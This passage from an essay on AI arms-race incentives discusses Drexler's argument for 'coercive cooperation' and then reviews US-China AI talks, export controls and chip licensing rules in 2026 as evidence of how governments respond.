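Haste is harder to prevent. TIME compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person starts to run because he thinks he can run more carefully than the others. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler argues that nobody can know enough about a rival's AI to be confident of winning. This uncertainty should discourage a careful leader, but it won't stop one who wrongly believes the chance of winning is 97 percent. A leader who expects to lose a lead may also prefer to use it early.

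Drexler's proposed remedy is "coercive cooperation", in which one country presses another to accept an arrangement that benefits both. He prefers warnings about what an arms race is likely to do to both sides over threats of punishment, which the other side may not believe. The pressure could still backfire if the rival saw it as an attempt to win.

Even a successful bargain might not benefit those who have no part in it. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* argues that people have squandered the abundance they already have, citing the treatment of farmed animals as an example.

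### The United States and China in 2026

US-China relations provide some evidence of how governments respond to these incentives. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines whether the greater danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI arrives. In 2026 the two governments tried to compete and cooperate at the same time.

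In September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement after the talks included this.

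China and the United States also tightened controls on technology. On 16 October, China proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, exempting technology that is already public (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). On 19 November, a US rule began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*). Chinese laboratories had used such centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them.

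These measures are more consistent with the objections than with paretotopia. Each government gave up little by agreeing to talk, and the controls hold back the other country without increasing what the two could share. The controls could still help the governments reach a bargain if one offered to relax them in return for limits it could check. Licensing also produces records of where chips are and who uses them, which inspectors would need under any agreement to limit AI. Drexler said in 2018 that serious policy discussion did not yet include the prospect of enormous abundance, so leaders may have failed to consider it rather than rejected it.

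Chip controls also affect the chances of winning. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in overseas data centres. A longer American lead could bring the United States closer to being confident enough of winning to think fighting is worthwhile, and could give China a reason to act before the lead grows.
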